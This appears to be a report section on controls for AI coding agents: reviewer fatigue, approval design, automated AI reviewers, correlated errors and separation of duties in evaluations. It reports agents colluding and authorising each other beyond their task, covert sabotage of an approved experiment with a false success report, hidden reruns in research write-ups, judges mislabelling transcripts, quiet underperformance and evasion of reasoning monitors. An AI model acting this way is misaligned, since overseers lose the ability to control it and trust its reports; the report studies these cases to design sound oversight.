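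### Evidence from reviews of AI-written code

Researchers have not established how often human reviewers catch serious flaws in code that agents write. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in such reviews as future work. In the closest experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code under different labels. Telling reviewers that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on their ratings, but telling them that the author was senior raised their ratings of identical code. Some reviewers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. The experiment measured opinions of the code and its author, not decisions to approve.

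Records from open-source projects show how much attention reviewers give, but not how good it is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research codebases, people formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users of agents account for most of it. Among contributors who operated fleets of agents, the review rate was below 30%. By contrast, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which analyzed 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This may be because they were more careful or because the code needed more correction.

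Developers' own accounts are less reassuring. In a survey of 116 people, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that only 25% read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that, of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Even a lab with excellent code reviewers therefore needs separate controls on the commands that agents run while writing code.

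### Designing the approval step

**Approvers can be given fewer, larger decisions.** An agent can run commands freely inside a sandbox if nothing it does there can affect anything outside. A person then decides only whether to approve the plan and whether to let the result leave the sandbox. The second decision is necessary because agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the scope of the task, as *Let the Agent Do It?* observes. Decisions can also become too large, as when Bashi AI's agents combined eight pull requests into one. A sensible limit for each decision is one purpose that the approver can state in a sentence.

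**Labs should gather the evidence without the agent.** In Hossain and colleagues' design, the facts on the screen come from a recorder that never uses the agent's account of its actions. A lab can do the same for code. In the earlier example of a filter that removed too many documents from the training text, a separate system could run the old and new filters and show the approver how many documents the change lets in, how many of those contain answers to the lab's evaluation questions, and a random sample of them. The count of documents containing answers would expose the problem that the researcher and the agent both missed.

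**Judge the change before reading the explanation.** The review tool can enforce the order:

1. The approver sees the request, the code and the independent evidence.
2. The approver writes a sentence on what the change does and enters a provisional decision.
3. The tool reveals the agent's explanation.
4. The approver makes a final decision, and the tool keeps both.

If the approver's sentence does not match the agent's explanation, one of them has misunderstood the change. Anthropic applies a stricter version of this idea to its classifier, which never sees the agent's prose, so that prose cannot lead it to a bad decision. Nobody appears to have tested the sequence on human code reviewers, and it will slow them down when the code is unfamiliar, so it is best kept for changes that require a person's approval. Given what Butler and colleagues found about seniority, the tool could also hide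 the requester's name until the third step, while still checking automatically that the approver and the requester are different people.

**Plant known bad changes.** Seeded tests measure attention, and they may also improve it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding extra displays with a known T, and telling the students afterwards that it had been there, helped them find more of the real ones. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. A lab that plants only obvious back doors would mostly train its reviewers to find obvious back doors. Seeding can also increase false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The test system must block every planted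 change from merging, whatever the reviewer decides. (A later section covers how many tests a lab needs.)

Some simpler remedies have a poor record. Becker and colleagues note that making people wait before answering did not eliminate the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at. Disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds is therefore unlikely to achieve much. Adding a second searcher has produced mixed results.

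**Refusing should be safe.** An approver needs the authority to stop a change and a manager who does not miss a deadline when they do. WorldCom's bookkeepers lacked both. The lab should count a refusal as completed work and require no more than a one-sentence reason. Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for some targets helped people detect the rare ones in laboratory searches, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. A refusal also has to stay in force, because agents look for another route when someone denies a request, and a requester may try a more lenient colleague. The system should send a revised request back to the person who refused the original, or show the refusal to the next reviewer.

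### A fixed number of hours and eight times the code

None of this works if approvers don't have time to review changes. If ten reviewers each spend four hours a week on approvals and a proper review takes 30 minutes, they can handle 80 changes a week. If agents produce 640 changes a week, the reviewers' 40 hours allow 3 minutes and 45 seconds for each.

Suppose also that eight of the 640 changes contain a serious flaw, that a proper review catches 60% of such flaws and that a hurried one catches 10%. These rates are only illustrative, but they show the choice:

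- If the reviewers skim everything, they catch 0.8 flaws a week on average.
- If they properly review 80 changes chosen at random, those 80 will contain one flaw on average, and they catch 0.6.
- If they properly review the 80 riskiest changes, and half of the flawed ones are among them, they catch 2.4.

Choosing changes by risk works better than skimming as long as the selection includes more than one in six of the flawed changes. Random selection would include one in eight, so the risk rating only has to be slightly better than chance. Some of the 80 places should still go to randomly chosen changes, in case an agent has disguised a harmful one.

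Under its approval rules, the lab may not be free to choose. If 200 of the 640 changes need approval from an independent person, reviewing them properly would take 100 hours. The lab can find another 60 hours of reviewers' time, merge 120 fewer of those changes each week, or openly decide that some of them no longer need a person's approval.

A workload cap forces that decision. Here the cap would be eight full reviews per person per week, after which changes wait. Managers will deal with a growing queue because it is visible and annoying. Without a cap, reviews get shorter instead, possibly without anyone outside the team noticing. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors should see the volume of agents' pull requests relative to reviewers' capacity. A lab may also want a limit per sitting, although Anthropic's figure for 50 permission prompts does not measure how many code reviews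 a person can do before tiring.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

A lab can look for rubber-stamping in its approval records, but every sign has an innocent explanation, and people can fake some of them.

| Sign | Why it is worrying | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate close to 100% | The approver may accept everything. | If one change in 1,000 deserves refusal, a perfect approver still approves 99.9%. |
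| Very short reviews | Nobody could have read the change. | A one-line fix may need only seconds, and a long review may be an open window on an unattended screen. |
| No comments | The approver found nothing to question. | A good change needs no comment, and a rule that requires one will produce "looks good". |
| One reviewer refuses far fewer changes than colleagues | That reviewer may be lenient, and requesters may seek them out. | The reviewer may receive easier changes or work with more careful people. |
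| Faster approvals late in the day or when the queue is long | The approver may be tired or under pressure. | Reviewers may leave the easy changes until last. |
| Missed seeded tests | The approver did not notice a known problem. | The test may have been unusually hard, and anyone can miss one. |

Comparisons of reviewers' refusal rates are unreliable when samples are small. A reviewer who refuses 2% of changes on average has a 13% chance of refusing none in 100. Frequent refusals do not prove good judgement either. With Hossain and colleagues' best design, people wrongly refused about 14% of harmless requests. If that rate held where only one request in 100 was harmful, about 19 out of every 20 refusals would be mistaken. Requesters would soon learn to dispute refusals, and reviewers might learn to give in.

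Counting reviews is even less informative. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for open-source projects. About 39% received some review, but people took part in reviewing only 16%. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check. The researchers counted most of the rest as human review, a category that included "thanks" and "done" as well as detailed criticism.

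A lab can better judge whether approvers read the changes by combining signs that are hard to fake together. Review time is more informative when compared with the size and difficulty of the change, as are refusal rates when the lab assigns changes at random. The sentence the approver wrote before seeing the agent's explanation is also useful, because someone else can check it against the code. An approver who regularly describes changes wrongly, approves them in seconds and misses seeded tests is probably not reading them. If most of the team shows this pattern, the lab should look at the workload before blaming the reviewers.

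## Using one AI agent to approve another's work

When a lab has more changes than its approvers can read, it may let an automated reviewer make some of the decisions, as Anthropic, Vercel and Intercom already do. An automated reviewer does not get tired and can keep up with the agents it checks. But it may have had the same training as those agents, in which case its approval is not an independent judgement, even though the log shows two names.

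### How OpenAI's Auto-review works

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a set folder and run local commands without asking. It needs approval for anything beyond that, such as connecting to the internet. The user used to give that approval. In Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second Codex agent gives it instead. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the steps:

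1. Codex reaches the edge of the sandbox and asks to run an action outside it.
2. The reviewer weighs what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.
3. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, it gives Codex its reasons, and Codex can look for a safer way to continue.
4. After repeated refusals, the system stops the agent's work.

The reviewer's job is to prevent serious harm, such as leaking data, weakening security settings or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a file. However, it will approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested, so it checks the agent but not the requester. An engineer who wanted to send data out of the company could ask the agent to do it.

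OpenAI had good reason to stop relying on users. Some had switched the sandbox off, and a sizable minority had set a rule allowing any command that began with "python", which covers almost any Python program an agent might write. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session without the usual checks.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the AI reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

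The snapshot shows how rarely the reviewer interrupts work, but not how often its decisions are correct. Trębacz and colleagues also report that it approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, this agreement is weak evidence of good judgement.

Real work contains too few dangerous actions to test the reviewer properly, so OpenAI built synthetic ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent tried to do something harmful that the user had not intended, such as transferring data or making an irreversible change. It refused 99.3% of cases in which hidden instructions had misled the agent into trying to run remote code, expose secrets or upload data. The second rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because it rated them as not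 serious enough to refuse, and that its researchers often agreed.

If the reviewer caught 90.3% of dangerous requests in real use, and all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct, it would miss about 75 dangerous requests per million actions. That rate may be acceptable for mistakes a lab can reverse, but it is harder to accept for theft of model weights, because one miss could be enough for the theft to succeed.

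Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming. A model hiding its intent could make a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. In the snapshot, 93% of actions took place in the sandbox. An agent could write a harmful edit to training code there, so the resulting pull request needs a separate review.

Explaining a refusal helps a well-meaning agent find a safer method, as Codex does in more than half of cases, but it also shows a badly behaved agent what to disguise. If a harmful request had a 10% chance of approval each time, an agent that could make five independent attempts would have a 41% chance of getting it approved at least once. The limit on repeated refusals is therefore essential.

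### Automated review of every pull request

OpenAI also uses AI to review finished code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reported that a code review model was reading every pull request in the company's internal codebases, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. Developers can react only to comments the model makes, so this figure contains little information about the flaws the model misses.

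A reviewer that reported every possible problem would bury developers in false alarms. Trębacz's rule is to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If p is the chance that the concern is correct, the rule is roughly:

p × harm avoided > cost of checking + (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes an hour and a false alarm wastes another hour. The reviewer should comment on a flaw that would take four hours to repair later only if it is at least 40% sure the flaw is real. If the repair would take 100 hours, 2% is enough. A lab that tunes one reviewer to suit developers working on ordinary code will probably make it comment too rarely on training code, where errors take far longer to repair.

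Trębacz had already seen people start to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to deploy. OpenAI monitors over-reliance by counting how many of the issues the reviewer raises remain in the code, and the problem was not yet prominent. That count would show if developers were ignoring the reviewer, but not if they were trusting it when it had missed something, which is the more dangerous form of over-reliance.

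Trębacz also noted that the same Codex model both wrote and reviewed the code, which creates a risk that the model will learn to write code it does not flag in review.

### When a second agent is a second actor

A reviewing agent counts as a second actor for a given kind of failure if whatever made the proposing agent fail would not also make the reviewer fail, and if the proposing agent cannot control the reviewer's decision. Giving the reviewer its own account is not enough to make its judgement independent.

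Whether one agent can catch another's failure depends on what caused it. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and adds a back door to its code. A new session of the same model that sees only the code has a reasonable chance of rejecting it, because it never read the page. But if the agent chose an unsafe method because its training data was full of examples of that method, the new session may well approve the code, because it was trained on the same data.

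| Reviewer | What it can catch | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| New session of the same model | Random slips, confusion from a long session, and the effects of instructions that only the first session read | Gaps and habits from training, and anything the model is inclined to hide |
| Another model from the same developer | The same, and some weaknesses peculiar to one model | Errors caused by data or training methods that both models share |
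| Another developer's model | The same, and some errors caused by one developer's methods | Errors common in public code and text, and problems that are hard for any model |
| Fixed rule or test | Every violation that it correctly defines, however persuasive the agent's explanation | Anything its writer did not foresee |

The new session is more useful when it has information that the first one lacked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked whether a draft risk assessment misrepresented or omitted anything. After 24 minutes, the model judged the section largely faithful but said that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for redacting an informative incident.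 The assessment concerned Claude models, a conflict of interest that the model acknowledged at the start. This single example doesn't show what the model missed, but a reviewer with only the draft could not have compared it with the record.

Unlike an AI approver, a fixed rule applies regardless of what any agent argues, but Jing's tests showed how often a harmful action can get around one. A rule is also less independent if the proposing agent wrote it or can edit it.

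### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the flaws they see, and r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same flaws. The share that both miss is:

m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term, m², is what two unrelated reviewers would both miss. The second is the extra overlap. With m = 10%, the result is:

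| Correlation (r) | Flaws that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At r = 0.5, the second reviewer catches 90% of all flaws but only 45% of those the first one missed. A lab that tested each reviewer separately would measure a 90% catch rate for both and might expect far more protection than it had.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not solve this. Suppose a model's training leaves it unable to detect 5% of flaws, and it misses about another 5% through random lapses. Two copies would together miss about 5.3%, and a hundred would still miss 5%.

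Programmers who work separately can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), which tested whether having separate teams write the same program would avoid shared errors, as software engineers had hoped. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Every version was right more than 99% of the time, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

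Language models have more in common than those programmers did. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across developers. Using a competitor's model as the reviewer therefore helps less than it might seem to, particularly for frontier models.

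*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This extends earlier findings of self-preference, in which a model favours its own output. A reviewer with this bias would be most lenient towards copies of itself.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the same conformity in agents at work. In one experiment, 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name. In another, agents had to create something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

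Different working methods can reduce the overlap. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, in two ways. Agents working alone in assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws, while a group that could coordinate and choose where to look found 266. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because the group used about four times as much text and made roughly half of its findings in places where the other agents had not been looking. It also does not measure how many flaws both missed. Still, the result suggests that copies of a model do not have to search in the same way, and that a lab can benefit from giving each reviewing agent a different task.

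None of these results provides a value of r for agents reviewing code. Multiple-choice questions are very different from pull requests, and models that prefer the same names don't necessarily miss the same flaws. A lab would have to measure r itself by giving two reviewers the same set of known flaws. If each reviewer missed 20 out of 200 flaws and 11 of those misses were the same, r would be 0.5. Reviewers whose misses were unrelated would have about two in common.

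### Collusion by agreement, persuasion and habit

The formula covers accidental errors. Agents can also defeat a check by acting together, and they sometimes do so without any instruction to collude.

Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A proposing agent and its reviewer might similarly agree on what to approve if they could exchange private messages, although a reviewer would not normally have the sellers' direct financial reason to collude.

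OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a closer parallel to a false approval. In July 2026, agents breached Hugging Face during OpenAI's cyber security evaluations. OpenAI lists unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals among the causes. It believes the models began communicating because they had learned to collaborate in other training tasks and carried the habit over to tasks where they were supposed to work alone.

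One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on their improvised message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Although the message looked like an approval, the agent that sent it had no authority to approve anything.

The agents did not always give in to each other. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited the others to consent or veto, another agent rejected the idea. Other agents saw what was happening on the board and refused to take part. But whether anyone objected depended on which agents happened to read the message, so these objections were too unreliable to serve as a control.

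Auto-review had not been running in the evaluations where the incident happened, but OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI does not give the share flagged, and the agents had not been trying to get past a reviewer. They might have worded their requests differently if one had been in place.

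An agent can persuade others without messaging them directly. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's August risk report, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while looking for training data that would seem harmless to monitors but make a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about helping to evade monitoring. It decided to stop looking for new methods and only refine existing ones, and recorded this in the notebook. Agents that read the entry did the same. The automated scores still looked normal, and people discovered the change three days later, when someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

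The agents' motive may have been good. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi questions whether Anthropic should want a model to comply with such a request, and argues that the real problem was that the agents did not refuse openly. For designing controls, how the decision spread matters more than the motive. If several reviewing agents shared a notebook, a single entry describing a certain warning as usually a false alarm could lead all of them to ignore it. People found the refusal because an agent had written it down. Anthropic argues in its risk report that catastrophic harm from this kind of widespread underperformance is likely to be mitigated, partly because severe delays would be obvious. A delay did lead to the discovery here, but a reviewer that lowered its standards would speed up the work rather than delay it.

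Agents can also act together without communicating. When Anthropic removed all direct communication from its simulated market, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, agents built on the same model adopted the same strategy and all betrayed each other simultaneously, which lowered their rewards. A proposer and a reviewer built on one model could similarly both treat a shortcut as acceptable. An investigator would find no suspicious message, so a lab can detect this kind of collusion only by testing what the reviewer approves.

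### Better than a tired person, but with the proposer's blind spots

The best argument for automated reviewers is that the alternative is often a person who barely checks the work, like many of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study. Automated reviewers can also flag problems that a capable engineer would dismiss. Trębacz recalled rejecting some of the reviewer's comments on their own code, then finding after investigating for an hour that the comments were correct.

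The argument against AI reviewers is that they can be accurate on average and still miss the flaws that matter. An agent that submits a flawed change has usually failed to notice the flaw, so the flaws that reach the reviewer are the ones that models of its kind tend to miss. A catch rate measured on flaws from other sources could therefore overstate how many of these the reviewer will catch.

The formula can help a lab decide which reviewer to add. Suppose one automated reviewer misses 10% of flaws, and the lab can add either a copy of it, with r = 0.5, or a person whose misses are unrelated to the reviewer's. The copy would reduce the share of flaws that get through to 5.5%. A person who misses 55% of flaws when working alone would achieve the same result, and a careful approver with enough time may miss fewer. A person who caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, would reduce the share only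 to 8.6%, so the copy would be better unless r were above about 0.85.

So a lab gains little by adding a hurried person to an automated reviewer, and may gain a lot by adding an attentive one, even if that person is much less accurate than the machine.

An agent that wanted to sabotage a system by hiding a back door would look for one that its reviewer would pass. If the reviewer were a copy of itself, the agent could use its own judgement to predict what would pass. An average miss rate of 10% therefore offers little reassurance, because a saboteur can deliberately choose flaws that the reviewer is likely to miss. Changes to training code, permissions and monitoring still need independent human reviewers, however well the automated reviewer performs in ordinary use.

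### Making the reviewer more independent

**A lab should compare candidate reviewers on the flaws that its existing reviewer misses.** The most accurate candidate overall may mostly catch the same flaws as the existing one. An independent model that misses 30% of flaws would reduce the share that gets through from 10% to 3%, compared with 5.5% for the more accurate copy. A lab that does not want to send its training code to a competitor can run another developer's downloadable model on its own computers. But it should not choose a weak model only because it is different, since Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and what the user intended.

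**The reviewer needs its own information.** Like a human approver, it should have evidence that the proposing agent did not gather, such as the original request from the system that logged it. It also needs enough context. Trębacz found that the reviewer did considerably better with access to the whole codebase than with only the edited lines. The two agents should not share a notebook or a private channel.

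If several agents review the same change, each should record a verdict before seeing the others'. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to single members favoured the right one. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups built on the other models. An agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups tended to converge on what everyone already knew, so discussion could lead a panel of reviewers to drop the one objection that mattered. Any serious objection should therefore go to a person instead of to a vote.

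**The reviewer should have a different aim.** Training rewards the proposing agent for finishing its task, which gives it a reason to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer should have no stake in whether the task gets finished. Different aims can matter even between copies of one model. When Anthropic gave three copies incompatible instructions for rewriting the same software, they disabled each other's accounts and killed each other's programs. Many runs ended in a truce, including 98% of those with Mythos 5. Copies evidently do not cooperate just because they are copies, but the sabotage also shows the risk of making agents rivals. To limit that risk, a reviewer should have no power beyond refusing a change.

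Training rewards can also gradually make a reviewer less reliable. Trębacz suggested that developers' reactions could be used as a training signal. That should make comments more useful, but it could also teach the reviewer to avoid objections that annoy people, including correct ones. The lab should give at least as much weight to the serious flaws the reviewer catches in tests as to developers' reactions.

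The proposing agent should not learn from the verdicts of the reviewer that checks its work, or it may learn to satisfy that reviewer without writing safer code. Something similar may already have happened at Anthropic, where the system that calculated training rewards sometimes had accidental access to models' written reasoning. Mythos Preview had the most exposure, in 5.1% of training episodes, and was later noticeably better at hiding bad behaviour from monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi reports that Anthropic believes the exposure did substantial damage. A lab that wants to use a reviewer's comments in training should use a different reviewer for the actual approvals and keep that reviewer's verdicts out of training.

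## Separating duties in experiments and evaluations

An approver can compare a code change with the request that led to it. An experiment is harder to check because its result is a judgement, such as "the looser filter produces a better model". Whoever chooses the test, runs it and writes it up can shape that judgement without breaking any access rules.

Ordinary choices about how to run an evaluation can change its result a great deal. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's public report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an automated evaluation in which the model did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages long tasks) as with the standard one. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models mislabelled transcripts. Raising one model's output limit from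 10,000 to 32,000 tokens increased its measured rate from 50.0% to 74.4%, because the lower limit had cut off some answers. The researchers disclosed both choices, but an agent could have tried both settings and reported only the one it preferred without breaking any access rule.

### The steps and the pairs to keep apart

| Step | Duty | How its holder could shape the answer | Keep apart from |
|---|---|---|---|
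| Experiment: hypothesis and success measure | Propose | Pick a measure that is almost bound to improve | Compute approval, and any view of the results |
| Experiment: compute approval | Approve | Pay for repeated attempts until one looks good | Hypothesis |
| Experiment: run | Execute | Repeat a run until chance favours it, or run something else | Control of the run log |
| Experiment: analysis | Record | Drop inconvenient runs | Control of the raw results |
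| Experiment: write-up | Record | Leave out failed attempts | Accepting the finding |
| Evaluation: test design | Propose | Omit the tasks that would reveal a problem | Being the model under test |
| Evaluation: running | Execute | Choose settings that raise or lower the score | Being the model under test |
| Evaluation: grading | Record | Read doubtful answers generously | Being the model under test, or having a stake in the result |
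| Evaluation: triage | Approve, in effect | Pass over transcripts that people should see | Being the model under test |
| Evaluation: release decision | Approve | Accept weak evidence to meet a launch date | Every other step |

Triage looks like clerical work, but if nobody reads the transcripts that a triage agent passes over, the agent has in effect approved them.

The most important separation is between the model under test and the work of building or grading the test. A lab that tests for dangerous abilities hopes for a low score, so if the model introduces a bug that lowers its own score, people have little reason to look for it. Where possible, the lab should also exclude copies of the model and closely related models from the same developer from this work, since they may share its blind spots.

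Other pairs of duties need less separation. The researcher who chose the success measure is often the best person to analyse the results. They can safely do both if, before the first run, they record the measure where neither they nor their agents can edit it. This provides much of the protection that a second person would.

### What agents leave out of their write-ups

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI measured their results against the gain that human researchers had achieved in a recent paper that neither model had seen.

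On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it also slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

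If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement on each run, the chance of at least one apparent success in 20 runs is 64%. Readers can tell such a success from a real discovery only if they see all 20 runs, not just the best one. The job launcher should therefore attach the complete list of runs to every write-up, rather than leaving this to the experimenter, who has a result to defend.

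Epoch tested only one research problem, so its findings do not establish how common misleading reports are in general. They do suggest that a model can perform better without disclosing more. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, achieved the highest score using a partial version of the method in the human paper, which was probably in its training data. It did not mention where the method came from.

*Shadow evaluations* are another way to check agents' research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' writers, who graded the results, rejected both. They knew the subject unusually well, although they may have preferred their own approach. One recurring failure was poor judgement about what counts as publishable research,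 which is a reason not to let an agent decide when its own project is finished.

An agent can also misreport what ran. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI lab in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment meant to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The project lead, played by another AI model, overruled the objection. Gemini then found that the training job would load a stored file without checking that it matched the approved one. It substituted a file of zeros, so the run removed nothing, and reported that the run had succeeded. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file.

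Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. These figures do not predict how often covert intervention would happen in a real lab, because the researchers had searched for situations that would provoke it, and in 12 of Gemini's 20 runs its output expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

The one-time approval described earlier would have stopped the substitution if the hash had covered the stored file. In another version of the scenario, the project lead caught Gemini by comparing the saved models byte by byte. Both checks use what the run used or produced as evidence. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same principle for agents that operate X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory: an agent's statement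 that it has finished must never replace the record of what the system executed or who authorised it.

### Models that work on their own evaluations

In the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

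The people involved had separate duties. Specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, another team reviewed and criticised the report, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided which safeguards the model needed. But anyone who relied on the automated results was also relying on software that the model had helped to repair. Citibank's three reviewers had a similar problem when they all relied on the same screen and misunderstood it.

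Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It argued that models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second argument is partly circular if any of the tests for those goals ran on that infrastructure. Some of the evidence did not depend on that software, including trials with human participants and assessments by outside experts. Anthropic based its conclusion about the model's research ability mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. That evidence was harder for the model to influence, but it came from employees of the company that wanted to release the model.

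More recent disclosures show that models still play a large part in grading. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the grading for the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, published in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge model then scored it. The scores indicated that Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. A model that recognises a test can influence the result without access to the test's code, so it can still have some influence after being removed from the evaluation team.

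An outside evaluator can take over some of the grading. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. It had access to the model and to information that Anthropic supplied through a questionnaire and an interview. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Publishing any edits Anthropic made would let readers judge whether they affected the summary's conclusions.

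A lab cannot simply forbid changes to an evaluation, because many tests are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding test, are broken. The estimate comes from a review by agents under human supervision and a separate review by human annotators. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's latest reviews graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four others lacked enough information for a verdict.

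Repairing an evaluation can change a model's score substantially. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a model that solved 90% of the rest would score only 63%. An agent can point out broken tasks, but a person should decide which to remove, without seeing which models passed them. Otherwise it is easy to find faults only in the tasks that give an unwelcome result.

### Judges that change the label

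Lynch and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge would grade honestly when it disliked the consequences. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, because the work would distress AI subjects or support mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

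The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed what they told the judge about the label's use. In the standard version, "non-compliant" transcripts would become negative examples that taught future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, "compliant" transcripts would become the negative examples. Each percentage below comes from 90 judgements:

| Version | Wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels from Claude Opus 4.8 |
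|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Reversed | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Standard, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

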